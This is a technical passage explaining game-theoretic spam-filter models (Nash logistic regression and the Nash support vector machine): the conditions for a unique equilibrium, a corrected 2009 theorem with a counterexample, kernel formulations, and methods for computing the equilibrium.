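The next step is to show that the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. Let $u_0$ be an arbitrary change to the weights and $u_i$ an arbitrary change to message $i$. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the slope and curvature of a loss at the score $w \cdot \dot{x}_i$, and let $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ be the smallest curvatures of the two regularizers in any direction. If the two losses have the same curvature $\ell''_i$ on every message, $u^\top J_r\, u$ is the sum of three parts. The curvature part is

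$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \ell''_i\, (u_0 \cdot \dot{x}_i + u_i \cdot w)^2.$$

The slope part is

$$\rho_L \lambda_L |u_0|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, (\ell'_{L,i} + \ell'_{G,i})\, u_0 \cdot u_i + \rho_G \lambda_G \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i |u_i|^2.$$

The remainder contains whatever curvature the regularizers have beyond $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$.

The curvature part is a sum of squares with non-negative factors, so it is never negative, but it can be zero. For example, halving all the weights and doubling all the features leaves every score, and therefore the losses, unchanged. For a small step in that direction, every square in the sum is zero, so a positive total has to come from the regularizers.

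**The slope part is positive if the regularizers are strong enough.** Its middle term can be negative, and the question is whether the other two outweigh it. Brückner and colleagues answer this by computing eigenvalues, but completing the square leads to the same bound. For a given $u_0$, the slope part is smallest when

$$u_i = -\frac{c_{L,i}\,(\ell'_{L,i} + \ell'_{G,i})}{2 \rho_G \lambda_G r_i}\, u_0.$$

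Inserting this, with $r_i = c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$, gives

$$|u_0|^2 \left( \rho_L \lambda_L - \frac{1}{\rho_G \lambda_G} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i} \left( \frac{\ell'_{L,i} + \ell'_{G,i}}{2} \right)^2 \right).$$

Let $\tau$ be the largest absolute value that the average of the two slopes can take. The bracket is then positive whenever

$$\rho_L \rho_G > \frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_L \lambda_G} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}.$$

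If $u_0$ is zero, only the last term of the slope part remains, and it is positive if at least one message changes.

**The remainder is not negative** if the data generator's regularizer fits together with the scaling factors. With the usual regularizers, it is exactly zero.

Adding the three parts shows that the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite everywhere, so the Nash equilibrium is unique by Rosen's theorem. Theorem 8 therefore requires the existence conditions and three more: equal curvature of the losses, the lower bound on $\rho_L \rho_G$, and a condition that links the cost factors to the data generator's regularizer.

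Later papers apply the same approach to other games. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) proves uniqueness for an approximate version of a game with several learners by writing the corresponding matrix as the sum of one positive definite and three positive semidefinite matrices. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) lets the players choose probability distributions and again derives uniqueness from a positive definite pseudo-Jacobian.

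### What the conditions mean

#### Equal curvature

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction, and it is the one that most limits what the model can describe. Two functions with the same second derivative differ by a straight line. Once the learner has chosen a loss, the data generator's loss for each class must therefore equal it plus a constant and a multiple of the score. The logistic losses satisfy this. On legitimate mail they are identical, and on spam

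$$\log(1 + e^{z}) = \log(1 + e^{-z}) + z.$$

More generally, suppose that the learner's loss depends only on $yz$ and that the data generator's loss is the same function with the sign of the score reversed. The condition then holds if the function has the same curvature at $z$ and $-z$, as the logistic loss does. The condition fails if the learner uses the logistic loss and the data generator's loss equals the score, because the logistic loss is curved and the data generator's loss is linear. The players can still have different cost factors and regularizers.

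The algebra shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $p = u_0 \cdot \dot{x}_i$ and $q = u_i \cdot w$ be the changes in the score that come from the weights and from the message. If the learner's loss has curvature $\alpha$ and the data generator's has curvature $\beta$, the curvature part for one message is proportional to

$$\alpha p^2 + (\alpha + \beta)\, p q + \beta q^2 = (p + q)(\alpha p + \beta q).$$

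For $\alpha = \beta$ this is a multiple of a square, but for any other values some choice of $p$ and $q$ makes it negative. Very strong regularizers can still outweigh this negative term, because the permitted weights and data are bounded. The equilibrium can therefore be unique without equal curvature, but the regularization strength needed then depends on how large the weights and features can get. With equal curvature and losses of bounded slope, it does not depend on those sizes.

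The conditions also require second derivatives to exist, so they rule out the plain hinge loss, which has a kink, and the count of mistakes, which jumps. Smoothed versions avoid this problem.

#### The lower bound on regularization

The bound applies to the product of the two regularization strengths, so a stronger regularizer for one player can make up for a weaker one for the other. If $\rho_G$ is small, senders can change their messages a lot, and the learner must penalize large weights more heavily to satisfy the bound. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since a learner should not closely fit training data that poorly resemble future mail.

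$\tau$ measures how far the two players pull the score in the same direction. On legitimate mail, both logistic losses rise with the score, and the average of their slopes can approach 1. On spam, one loss rises while the other falls, and the average stays below 1/2 in absolute value. Because the bound contains the square of $\tau$, including legitimate mail makes the bound up to four times as strict as it would be for spam alone.

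The cost factors matter as well. With the usual regularizers, $\lambda_L = 1$ and $\lambda_G = 1/n$, so the bound becomes

$$\rho_L \rho_G > \tau^2\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}.$$

If all messages count equally for both players, the sum $\sum c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}$ is $1/n$, so $n \sum c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}$ is 1 for any number of messages. With two messages, this value rises to 1.64 if both players give them factors of 0.9 and 0.1, and falls to 0.36 if one player reverses those factors. Uniqueness is therefore easier to guarantee when the players care about different messages.

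#### Cost factors and the price of changes

The last condition requires either that the two players have the same cost factor for each message or that the marginal cost of changing one message does not depend on the changes to the others. Squared distance satisfies the second option, so with the usual regularizers the two players' cost factors may differ freely.

Spammers write templates, and making the same change to a thousand messages from one template takes less work than changing each in its own way. A more realistic regularizer would reflect this by tying the messages together. The scaling factors $r_i$ would then multiply different rows of a connected matrix by different amounts, which can destroy positive definiteness. Theorem 8 covers such a regularizer only if the two players' cost factors are equal. Brückner and colleagues regard this restriction as a technical limitation.

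#### Sufficient but not necessary

Theorem 8's condition is stricter than necessary for the game about formal wording. That game has one message and equal cost factors, and $\tau$ can come arbitrarily close to 1 if the permitted ranges are wide. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique equilibrium only when $\rho_L \rho_G \ge 1$, the same condition as for Nash logistic regression with equal cost factors, but the equilibrium is already unique when $\rho_L \rho_G = 1/4$.

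The gap comes from Rosen's test, which covers every combination of choices, including those that neither player would make. Take $\rho_L = \rho_G = 0.6$, a product of 0.36, and consider the point $w = x' = 3$. The score is 9, so the filter is almost certain to block a message that both players want delivered. With $r_0 = r_1 = 1$, the pseudo-Jacobian there is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 1.00 \\ 1.00 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix},$$

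and $u = (1, -1)$ gives $u^\top J_r\, u \approx -0.8$. Other scaling factors do not help, since unequal ones only make the off-diagonal entries relatively larger. The test fails because of a point far from the only equilibrium.

Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, found the same kind of gap in a game where players share a resource such as network bandwidth. Each player pays a bid and receives a share in proportion to it. Earlier work had established that this game has a unique equilibrium, but the matrix test fails for every choice of scaling factors. They therefore developed a more general condition that covers this game.

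In tests on real mail, Brückner and colleagues could go below their bound by a factor of up to 4 and still reach a single equilibrium. The factor is the same in the one-message game, but this may be a coincidence because real mail is much more complicated.

### The error of 2009

Three years earlier, Brückner and Scheffer had published a theorem that would have guaranteed exactly one equilibrium under much weaker conditions. Besides convexity, smoothness and the usual conditions on the sets of choices, it required only that the two losses be monotonic in opposite directions, so that for each class one rises with the score while the other falls. It did not require a lower bound on the regularizers or equal curvature.

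In their proof, they also used Rosen's theorem and split the pseudo-Jacobian into parts, but they checked the parts using their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive. An ordinary matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, but a pseudo-Jacobian generally is not, because its rows come from different players' costs.

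Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found that the argument fails in two places. A simple matrix illustrates both:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only eigenvalue of $A$ is 1. But $u = (1, -1)$ gives $u^\top A\, u = -2$, so positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a non-symmetric matrix is positive definite. The transpose $A^\top$ also has 1 as its only eigenvalue, yet $A + A^\top$ has eigenvalues 6 and −2. So the sum of two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can have a negative eigenvalue.

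Brückner thanks Kanzow in the acknowledgements of the thesis for pointing out the shortcoming and helping to develop a revised version. The joint paper describes the earlier claims as "unproven", but a small calculation shows that the 2009 theorem is false.

A game can meet every condition of the 2009 theorem and still have three equilibria. An example is a game with one spam message and a single feature, such as how strongly the message promotes a product, whose original value is $x = 14$. The learner's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which falls as the score $z$ rises, and the data generator's is $\log(1 + e^{z})$, which rises with it. The regularizers are $0.1\, w^2/2$ for the learner and $0.1\, (x' - 14)^2/2$ for the data generator.

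| | Weight $w$ | Altered value $x'$ | Learner's cost | Data generator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh filter, heavy disguise** | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.28 |
| **Intermediate** | 1.23 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 9.72 |
| **Mild filter, light disguise** | 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.03 | 6.71 |

Both players do best with the mild filter and the light disguise. But if the learner trains the harsh filter and the sender prepares for the mild one, the sender's cost is 15.06, more than at any of the three equilibria.

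At the intermediate equilibrium, with $r_0 = r_1 = 1$, the flaw is visible in the numbers. The pseudo-Jacobian is the sum of one matrix that contains the curvature of the losses and another that contains their slopes and the regularizers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.14 \\ 0.14 & 0.07 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & -0.05 \\ 0.95 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.38 & 0.09 \\ 1.09 & 0.17 \end{pmatrix}.$$

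The curvature matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 0.35, and the slope matrix has complex eigenvalues with real part 0.10. Their sum nevertheless has eigenvalues of about 0.61 and −0.06. Rescaling the players' gradients cannot make the sum positive definite, because it multiplies the sum's negative determinant by a positive number, and a positive definite matrix has a positive determinant.

The entries −0.05 and 0.95 show why slopes of opposite sign are not enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium. The filter already classifies this message correctly with some confidence, so a further change in the score hardly matters to the learner, but it still matters a great deal to the sender. Because the slopes differ so much in size, they cancel only slightly. The 2012 theorem accounts for this through $\tau$. For these losses, it guarantees a unique equilibrium if $\rho_L \rho_G$ is at least 1/4, but the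 product in this game is 0.01.

The error also affects Brückner and Scheffer's algorithm for losses that are not antagonistic, because their proof that it converges relied on the same positive definite matrix. They had tested it with strengths for the adversary's regularizer as low as 0.005, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the filters the algorithm found were the only equilibria. Their result on antagonistic losses still holds, because it assumes that the equilibrium is unique.

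The corrected theorem does not settle whether the equilibrium is unique in two kinds of game. If the losses have equal curvature but the regularizers are weaker than the bound, there may be one equilibrium or several, as in the game about formal wording with products below 1. If the losses have different curvature, Theorem 8 gives no bound, so a modeller who wants to give senders their own loss has to examine the pseudo-Jacobian for that particular game.

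## What are Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine?

Brückner and colleagues designed two prediction games, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine, that meet the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. The games differ in the smooth loss that replaces the count of mistakes and blocked messages. Each name also refers to the classifier $w^*$ at the game's equilibrium.

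### Nash logistic regression

The two costs are

$$\theta_L(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot \dot{x}_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_L}{2} |w|^2,$$

$$\theta_G(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i} \log\left(1 + e^{w \cdot \dot{x}_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\dot{x}_i - x_i|^2.$$

Both players have the logistic loss, but the data generator's is always the loss for class −1, whether the message is spam or not.

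The penalty for changing a message depends only on the size of the change. In Brückner's geometric description, all points on a sphere around the original message carry the same penalty. A spammer therefore incurs the same penalty for deleting "pills" as for adding "Tuesday", though only the deletion weakens the sales pitch.

The score has no constant term. A learner could add one, but would have to penalize it like the other weights, because the theorem requires a regularizer that is strongly convex in everything the learner chooses.

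The conditions for an equilibrium to exist hold because the logistic loss is smooth and convex, both regularizers are strongly convex, and Brückner and colleagues restrict the players' choices to balls so large that their edges have no practical effect.

For the uniqueness conditions, write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before. The slopes and curvatures of the losses at score $z$ are

$$\ell_L' = -y\,\sigma(-yz), \qquad \ell_G' = \sigma(z), \qquad \ell_L'' = \ell_G'' = \sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z).$$

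1. **Equal curvature.** The two second derivatives are the same for both classes.
2. **Enough regularization.** The slopes add up to $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z)$ on spam, which lies between −1 and 1, and to $2\sigma(z)$ on legitimate mail, which lies between 0 and 2. Half the sum is always less than 1 in absolute value. Its largest value $\tau$ is also less than 1, because the players' bounded choices keep the scores bounded.
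3. **Separate prices for separate messages.** Squared distance satisfies this condition, so the two players' cost factors may differ freely.

The theorem requires $\rho_L \rho_G > \tau^2\, n \sum c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}$. Since $\tau < 1$, Nash logistic regression has exactly one equilibrium if

$$\rho_L \rho_G \;\ge\; n \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}.$$

If both players' cost factors are $1/n$ for every message, the right side is 1 and the condition becomes $\rho_L \ge 1/\rho_G$. For example, if $\rho_G = 8$, $\rho_L$ must be at least 0.125.

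### One spam message

An invented example is small enough to solve by hand. The filter looks only for the word "pills", and the single training message is a spam message that contains it, so $n = 1$, $x = 1$ and $y = +1$. The sender can change $x$ to any value $x'$, and a lower value stands for a heavier disguise. Both regularization strengths are 1, which is just enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium. The costs are

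$$\theta_L = \log(1 + e^{-wx'}) + \tfrac{1}{2} w^2, \qquad \theta_G = \log(1 + e^{wx'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - 1)^2.$$

Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

$$w = x'\,\sigma(-wx'), \qquad x' = 1 - w\,\sigma(wx').$$

To solve these, write $p$ for $\sigma(wx')$, so that $\sigma(-wx') = 1 - p$. Inserting the left equation into the right one gives

$$x' = \frac{1}{1 + p(1-p)}, \qquad w = \frac{1-p}{1 + p(1-p)}.$$

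The only remaining unknown is $p$, which must equal $\sigma(wx')$. Solving numerically gives $p \approx 0.569$, so $w \approx 0.346$ and $x' \approx 0.803$. Ordinary logistic regression trains on the unchanged message, so its weight satisfies $w = \sigma(-w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.401$.

The disguise has two opposing effects, which together make the equilibrium weight about 14% smaller. It lowers the probability the filter assigns to the message being spam, which raises the factor $\sigma(-wx')$ from 0.401 to 0.431 and would by itself increase the weight. But each unit of weight now adds only 0.803 to the score instead of 1, while the penalty on weight stays the same. This second effect is stronger, since $0.803 \times 0.431 \approx 0.346$, which is below 0.401.

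The smaller weight also gives the sender less reason to disguise the message. Against the ordinary filter, the sender's best response would be $x' \approx 0.769$, and the learner's cost would be 0.631, compared with 0.624 at the equilibrium.

### Many messages

With more messages and more words, the same two conditions hold for vectors. Write $z_i = w \cdot \dot{x}_i$ for the score of altered message $i$. If neither player's choice is at the edge of its permitted set, the equilibrium satisfies

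$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \dot{x}_i, \qquad \dot{x}_i = x_i - b_i\, w,$$

$$\text{with} \quad a_i = \frac{c_{L,i}\, y_i\, \sigma(-y_i z_i)}{\rho_L}, \qquad b_i = \frac{n\, c_{G,i}\, \sigma(z_i)}{\rho_G}.$$

The data generator thus moves every message directly against the filter's weights and makes the largest changes to the words the filter relies on most. The factor $b_i$ is large for messages the filter would block and close to zero for those it clearly lets through, so honest senders hardly change their mail.

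Inserting the condition for $\dot{x}_i$ into the one for $w$ gives

$$\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i\right) w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, x_i.$$

Under the uniqueness bound, the bracket is positive because only legitimate messages contribute negative terms, and these sum to more than −1. The equilibrium filter is therefore a weighted sum of the original training messages, even though the learner trains on altered ones.

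### A smooth replacement for the hinge loss

In Nash logistic regression, no $a_i$ is exactly zero, so every training message has some influence on the filter. In an ordinary SVM, messages well on the correct side have no influence, because the hinge loss is flat there. But the uniqueness theorem does not apply to the hinge loss, which has a kink at $yz = 1$.

Brückner considers the Huber loss, which rounds off the kink by replacing it with a piece of a parabola. This loss has a continuous slope, but its curvature still jumps where the parabola meets the straight lines.

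The hinge loss has to be smoothed, and its bend also has to be symmetric around zero. If a smooth version still bent around $yz = 1$, the learner's loss on a spam message would be curved near a score of 1 and the data generator's near a score of −1, which would violate the condition of equal curvature.

Brückner and colleagues introduced the trigonometric loss for this purpose. It is symmetric in this way and has a continuous second derivative. It joins two straight lines with a piece of a cosine curve, and a smoothness factor $s > 0$ sets the width of the curved part.

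| | $yz < -s$ | $-s \le yz \le s$ | $yz > s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss** | $-yz$ | $\frac{s - yz}{2} - \frac{s}{\pi} \cos\left(\frac{\pi yz}{2s}\right)$ | $0$ |
| **Slope** | $-y$ | $-\frac{y}{2}\left(1 - \sin\left(\frac{\pi yz}{2s}\right)\right)$ | $0$ |
| **Curvature** | $0$ | $\frac{\pi}{4s} \cos\left(\frac{\pi yz}{2s}\right)$ | $0$ |

All three rows are continuous. At $yz = -s$, for instance, both formulas give a loss of $s$, a slope of $-y$ and a curvature of 0.

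A message with a score on the correct side but less than $s$ from zero still has a positive loss, so $s$ replaces the hinge loss's margin. A filter with all weights at zero has a loss of about $0.18s$ on every message, so the learner's lowest cost is never higher than that. The penalty on weights therefore forces the weights towards zero as $s$ shrinks towards zero, so $s$ cannot be too small. Brückner's default is $s = 1$.

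### The Nash support vector machine

The Nash support vector machine has the same regularizers as Nash logistic regression, with the trigonometric loss $\ell^t$ in place of the logistic loss:

$$\theta_L(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \ell^t(w \cdot \dot{x}_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2} |w|^2,$$

$$\theta_G(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\, \ell^t(w \cdot \dot{x}_i,\, -1) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\dot{x}_i - x_i|^2.$$

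The curvatures are equal because the cosine has the same value at $z$ and $-z$. The slopes again add up to a number between −1 and 1 on spam and between 0 and 2 on legitimate mail. With the trigonometric loss, however, the sum actually reaches 2 when the filter gives a legitimate message a score of $s$ or more. This means that $\tau$ can be exactly 1, so the bound has to be strict:

$$\rho_L \rho_G \;>\; n \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}.$$

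As Brückner points out, this is the only difference between the two uniqueness conditions. The smoothness factor does not appear in the bound, which depends on the slopes of the losses, not their curvature.

The formulas for many messages still hold, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ now computed from the slopes of the trigonometric loss. For a message with a score of 4 on the correct side, the logistic loss has a slope of about 0.018 in absolute value, but the trigonometric loss with $s = 1$ has a slope of exactly 0. The message's $a_i$ is then zero, so it drops out of the weighted sum that defines the filter. The remaining messages are those that the filter misclassifies or scores less than $s$ from zero, like the support vectors of an ordinary SVM.

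The resulting filter is sparse in training messages rather than words, so it may depend on few messages and still give every word in them a weight. How many messages drop out depends on the data and on $\rho_G$, because the data generator lowers the scores of blocked spam and can move it back into the range where the learner's slope is not zero. A legitimate message with a score below $-s$ drops out for both players, because the data generator leaves it unchanged and the learner's weights do not depend on it.

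### Filters that are not linear in the words

A linear filter adds up the evidence word by word, so it cannot express that "urgent" and "transfer" are suspicious only in combination. One remedy is to map each message $x$ to a longer vector $\phi(x)$, for instance with one entry for every pair of words, and apply a linear filter to that vector. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this vector has 100 million entries. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures the similarity of two messages and equals the inner product $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, but can be computed without writing out the long vectors. For word pairs, the kernel is $k(x, x') = (x \cdot x')^2$.

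Brückner and colleagues give two ways to play the game with a kernel. Both restrict the players to the span of the training data, which is the set of weighted sums of $\phi(x_1), \ldots, \phi(x_n)$. They assume this restriction, but the formulas for many messages show that it excludes no equilibrium if the uniqueness bound holds and the permitted sets are large enough. The filter $w$ is then a weighted sum of the training vectors, and each altered message differs from its original only by a multiple of $w$. When the bound fails, the restriction can exclude equilibria. In the game about formal wording, the only training message is at 0, so the span contains only 0 and the two equilibria with a nonzero weight lie outside it.

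#### Dual weights

In the dual version, the players choose the coefficients of these weighted sums. The learner chooses a list $\alpha$ of $n$ dual weights, and the data generator chooses an $n \times n$ matrix $\Xi$:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \phi(x_i), \qquad \phi(\dot{x}_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Xi_{ij}\, \phi(x_i).$$

Column $j$ of $\Xi$ is a recipe for altered message $j$. If it contains 0.7 in row $j$ and 0.3 in the row of a newsletter, the sender blends 70% of the original spam message with 30% of the newsletter. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities $k(x_i, x_j)$ and $e_i$ the $i$-th column of the identity matrix $I$. The costs become

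$$\theta_L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \ell_L(\alpha^\top K\, \Xi\, e_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\, \alpha^\top K \alpha,$$

$$\theta_G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\, \ell_G(\alpha^\top K\, \Xi\, e_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n}\, \text{tr}\left((\Xi - I)^\top K\, (\Xi - I)\right),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $\Xi = I$, the data generator changes nothing and the learner's task is ordinary training with a kernel. To classify a new message $x$, the filter computes $\sum \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$ and checks the sign. With sparse dual weights, it has to compare the new message with only a few old ones.

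#### The kernel PCA map

The alternative is to build short explicit vectors that have the right inner products and then play the original game on them. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. The map starts from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, $K = V \Lambda V^\top$, and sends each message to

$$\phi_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \left(\Lambda^{1/2}\right)^{+} V^\top \left(k(x_1, x), \ldots, k(x_n, x)\right)^\top.$$

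The superscript + means replacing each nonzero diagonal entry with its reciprocal and leaving zeros unchanged. The new vectors have $n$ entries, and the inner product of any two training vectors is exactly $k(x_i, x_j)$. After training, the learner can convert $w$ into dual weights, $\alpha = V (\Lambda^{1/2})^{+} w$, so that classifying new mail takes less computation.

This version is the original game in different coordinates, so both uniqueness bounds apply to it unchanged. The dual version describes the same filters, but if two training messages are identical, as often happens with spam templates, many different lists $\alpha$ represent the same $w$.

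The map is useful even for filters that are linear in the words. In one experiment, Brückner and colleagues trained on 400 messages from a collection with 541,713 distinct terms. With the map, the data generator has to choose only 160,000 numbers instead of about 217 million.

### From vectors back to messages

Both versions let the data generator choose vectors instead of messages. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* explains that this helps because the score becomes linear in each player's choice. A convex loss then gives each player a convex cost. The drawback is that a real sender has to send a message, and so must find one whose vector is $\phi(\dot{x}_i)$, which is called the pre-image problem.

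Brückner and colleagues note that the problem typically has several solutions, and that this does no harm because all of them have the same costs for both players. There can be several when, for example, messages are represented as word lists, because two messages with the same words in a different order have the same vector.

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no solution. Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, explain that most vectors in the feature space do not correspond to any input. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, turns each input into a bell-shaped bump centred on it. A blend of two bumps with different centres is not a single bump, so no input produces it. The usual approach is to look for the input whose vector comes closest. Earlier methods used nonlinear optimization, while Kwok and Tsang, in *The Pre-Image Problem in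 Kernel Methods*, locate the input directly from its distances to other points, using only linear algebra.

The learner can train and use its filter without solving the pre-image problem. But an approximate solution does not have the same costs as the vector it replaces, so the filter may be trained on messages that nobody can write.

### The price of fractional words

The same mismatch arises without a kernel, because the model lets the data generator add or remove fractions of a word. Entries can also be negative, because Brückner and colleagues limit only the overall length of each altered vector in their experiments, and only loosely. If "pills" has a positive weight, then under the condition $\dot{x}_i = x_i - b_i w$, a spam message that never mentioned pills ends up with a negative amount of the word.

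Fractional changes also let the imagined sender evade the filter more easily than a real sender, who has to add or delete whole words. Under squared distance, changing 100 words by a tenth each incurs the same penalty as changing one word completely. If the words have equal weights, the 100 small changes move the score ten times as far.

In the game with one spam message, the equilibrium changes because a real sender can only keep "pills" or remove it. Against the weight 0.346, the sender's cost is 0.881 if it keeps the word and 1.193 if it removes it, so it keeps the word. The learner's best response to the unchanged message is the ordinary weight of 0.401, and the sender still does better to keep the word. Ordinary logistic regression is therefore the equilibrium filter when the sender can only keep or remove whole words. The lower weight of 0.346 protects against partial removal of a word,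 which is impossible for a real sender.

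## How is the equilibrium computed?

Each player's best response is easy to compute by itself. The learner's is ordinary training on the altered messages. In Nash logistic regression, the data generator's best response moves each message directly against $w$, so the only unknown is the message's new score $z_i$, which solves

$$z_i = w \cdot x_i - \frac{n\, c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\, |w|^2\, \sigma(z_i).$$

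The difficulty is to find a pair in which each choice is the best response to the other.

### Why taking turns can fail

The obvious approach is to let the players take turns, each making its best response to the other's last move. In the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, this led to a cycle. The same thing happens in the one-message game about "pills" if both regularization strengths are 0.2 instead of 1. Solving the two equilibrium conditions shows that this game still has exactly one equilibrium, at $w \approx 0.337$ and $x' \approx 0.138$. But if the message starts out unaltered and the learner moves first, the players make these choices:

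| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner's weight $w$** | 1.18 | −1.12 | 1.11 | −1.11 |
| **Altered value $x'$** | −0.74 | 1.71 | −0.72 | 1.72 |

When the players take turns responding to each other, weak regularizers let both overreact. The learner gives "pills" a large positive weight, and the sender responds with a negative amount of the word, which the model allows. A negative amount then indicates spam, so the learner makes the weight negative, and the sender puts the word back in and adds more. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the learner's error by about −5.3. With both regularization strengths at 1, the factor is about −0.19, so the error shrinks and the players converge to the equilibrium.

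Best responses can fail to converge even when the players have no conflict of interest. *Decomposition Algorithms for Generalized Potential Games* (Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone, 2011) adapts an example by Powell in which three players minimize the same cost. Each controls one number between −10 and 10, and the cost is convex in each number separately. From certain starting points, their best responses approach a cycle of six points, none of which is an equilibrium. One remedy studied in the paper is to penalize each player for moving far from its previous choice.

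### Why following the gradients can fail

Another simple approach is for both players to take a small step downhill on their own costs at the same time. Suppose the learner's cost is just the score $wx'$ and the data generator's is $-wx'$, without regularizers. The only equilibrium is $(0, 0)$. From $w = 1$, $x' = 0$, a step of size 0.1 leads to $(1, 0.1)$. Every step of this size multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times its starting value. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards because each step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, show that on this problem no schedule of non-negative step sizes leads to convergence.

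Regularizers add a pull towards the centre. If each player in this example also has a penalty of 0.05 times the square of its choice, the spiral turns inwards for any step size below about 0.198. Gradient steps also converge in prediction games that meet the uniqueness condition, provided the steps are small enough. But the largest step size that works depends on the curvature of both costs over all permitted choices, which is hard to know in advance, and very small steps make progress slow. Brückner and colleagues therefore use two methods that choose the step size during the computation.

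### Method one: line search on the total saving

In ordinary training, a step has helped if the learner's cost went down. In a game, one player's cost may go up because the other's choice improved, so neither cost measures progress. The Nikaido-Isoda function, introduced in 1955, measures progress by adding up how much each player would reduce its cost by switching to a different choice while the other's choice stays fixed.

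As in the uniqueness proof, Brückner and colleagues split the data generator into $n$ players, one for each message. Let $a = (w, \dot{D})$ be the current pair and $b = (w', \dot{D}')$ a proposed one. Write $\dot{D}^{(i)}$ for the current data with only message $i$ replaced by its proposed version. Then

$$\Psi_r(a, b) = \theta_L(w, \dot{D}) - \theta_L(w', \dot{D}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \left( \theta_G(w, \dot{D}) - \theta_G(w, \dot{D}^{(i)}) \right),$$

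with the same scaling factors $r_i = c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$ as before. The total possible saving is the maximum over all proposals:

$$M(a) = \max_{b}\, \Psi_r(a, b).$$

**$M(a)$ is zero exactly when $a$ is a Nash equilibrium.** Each player's term in the sum depends only on that player's own proposal, so $M(a)$ is the weighted sum of the largest reduction in cost each player can achieve by changing only its own choice. None of these reductions is negative, because a player can always propose its current choice and leave its cost unchanged. The sum is therefore zero exactly when no player can reduce its cost by deviating alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

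This turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimization problem whose lowest value is known in advance. It also lets the learner check any candidate solution. If $M$ is 0.001, the learner cannot save more than 0.001 by switching filters. However, *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian, 2025) points out that each saving is calculated as if the other players do not switch, so $M$ is not what the players would save if they all switched at once.

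The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any weights $w$ and the unaltered messages.
2. Compute each player's best response to the current pair. Let $d$ be the difference between these best responses and the current choices.
3. Try the full step to the best responses. If it does not lower $M$ by at least $\delta\, |d|^2$, try a fraction $\beta$ of the step, then $\beta^2$, and so on. A fraction $t$ of the step has to lower $M$ by at least $\delta\, t\, |d|^2$.
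4. Move to the first point that passes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the squared length of a move is at most $\varepsilon$.

In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues set $\delta = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-14}$. They stop the run and count it as a failure if the step needs more than 30 reductions, by which point it is about $10^{-21}$ of its full length.

The line search is "inexact" because it accepts any sufficient decrease instead of looking for the best point along the line. *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008) provides the theory. Some earlier methods moved towards the best responses by fractions that shrank on a fixed schedule, such as $1/k$ in iteration $k$, which is very slow in practice. Others minimized $M$ exactly along the line, which takes a lot of computation because every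 evaluation of $M$ requires recomputing all the best responses.

#### The one-message example

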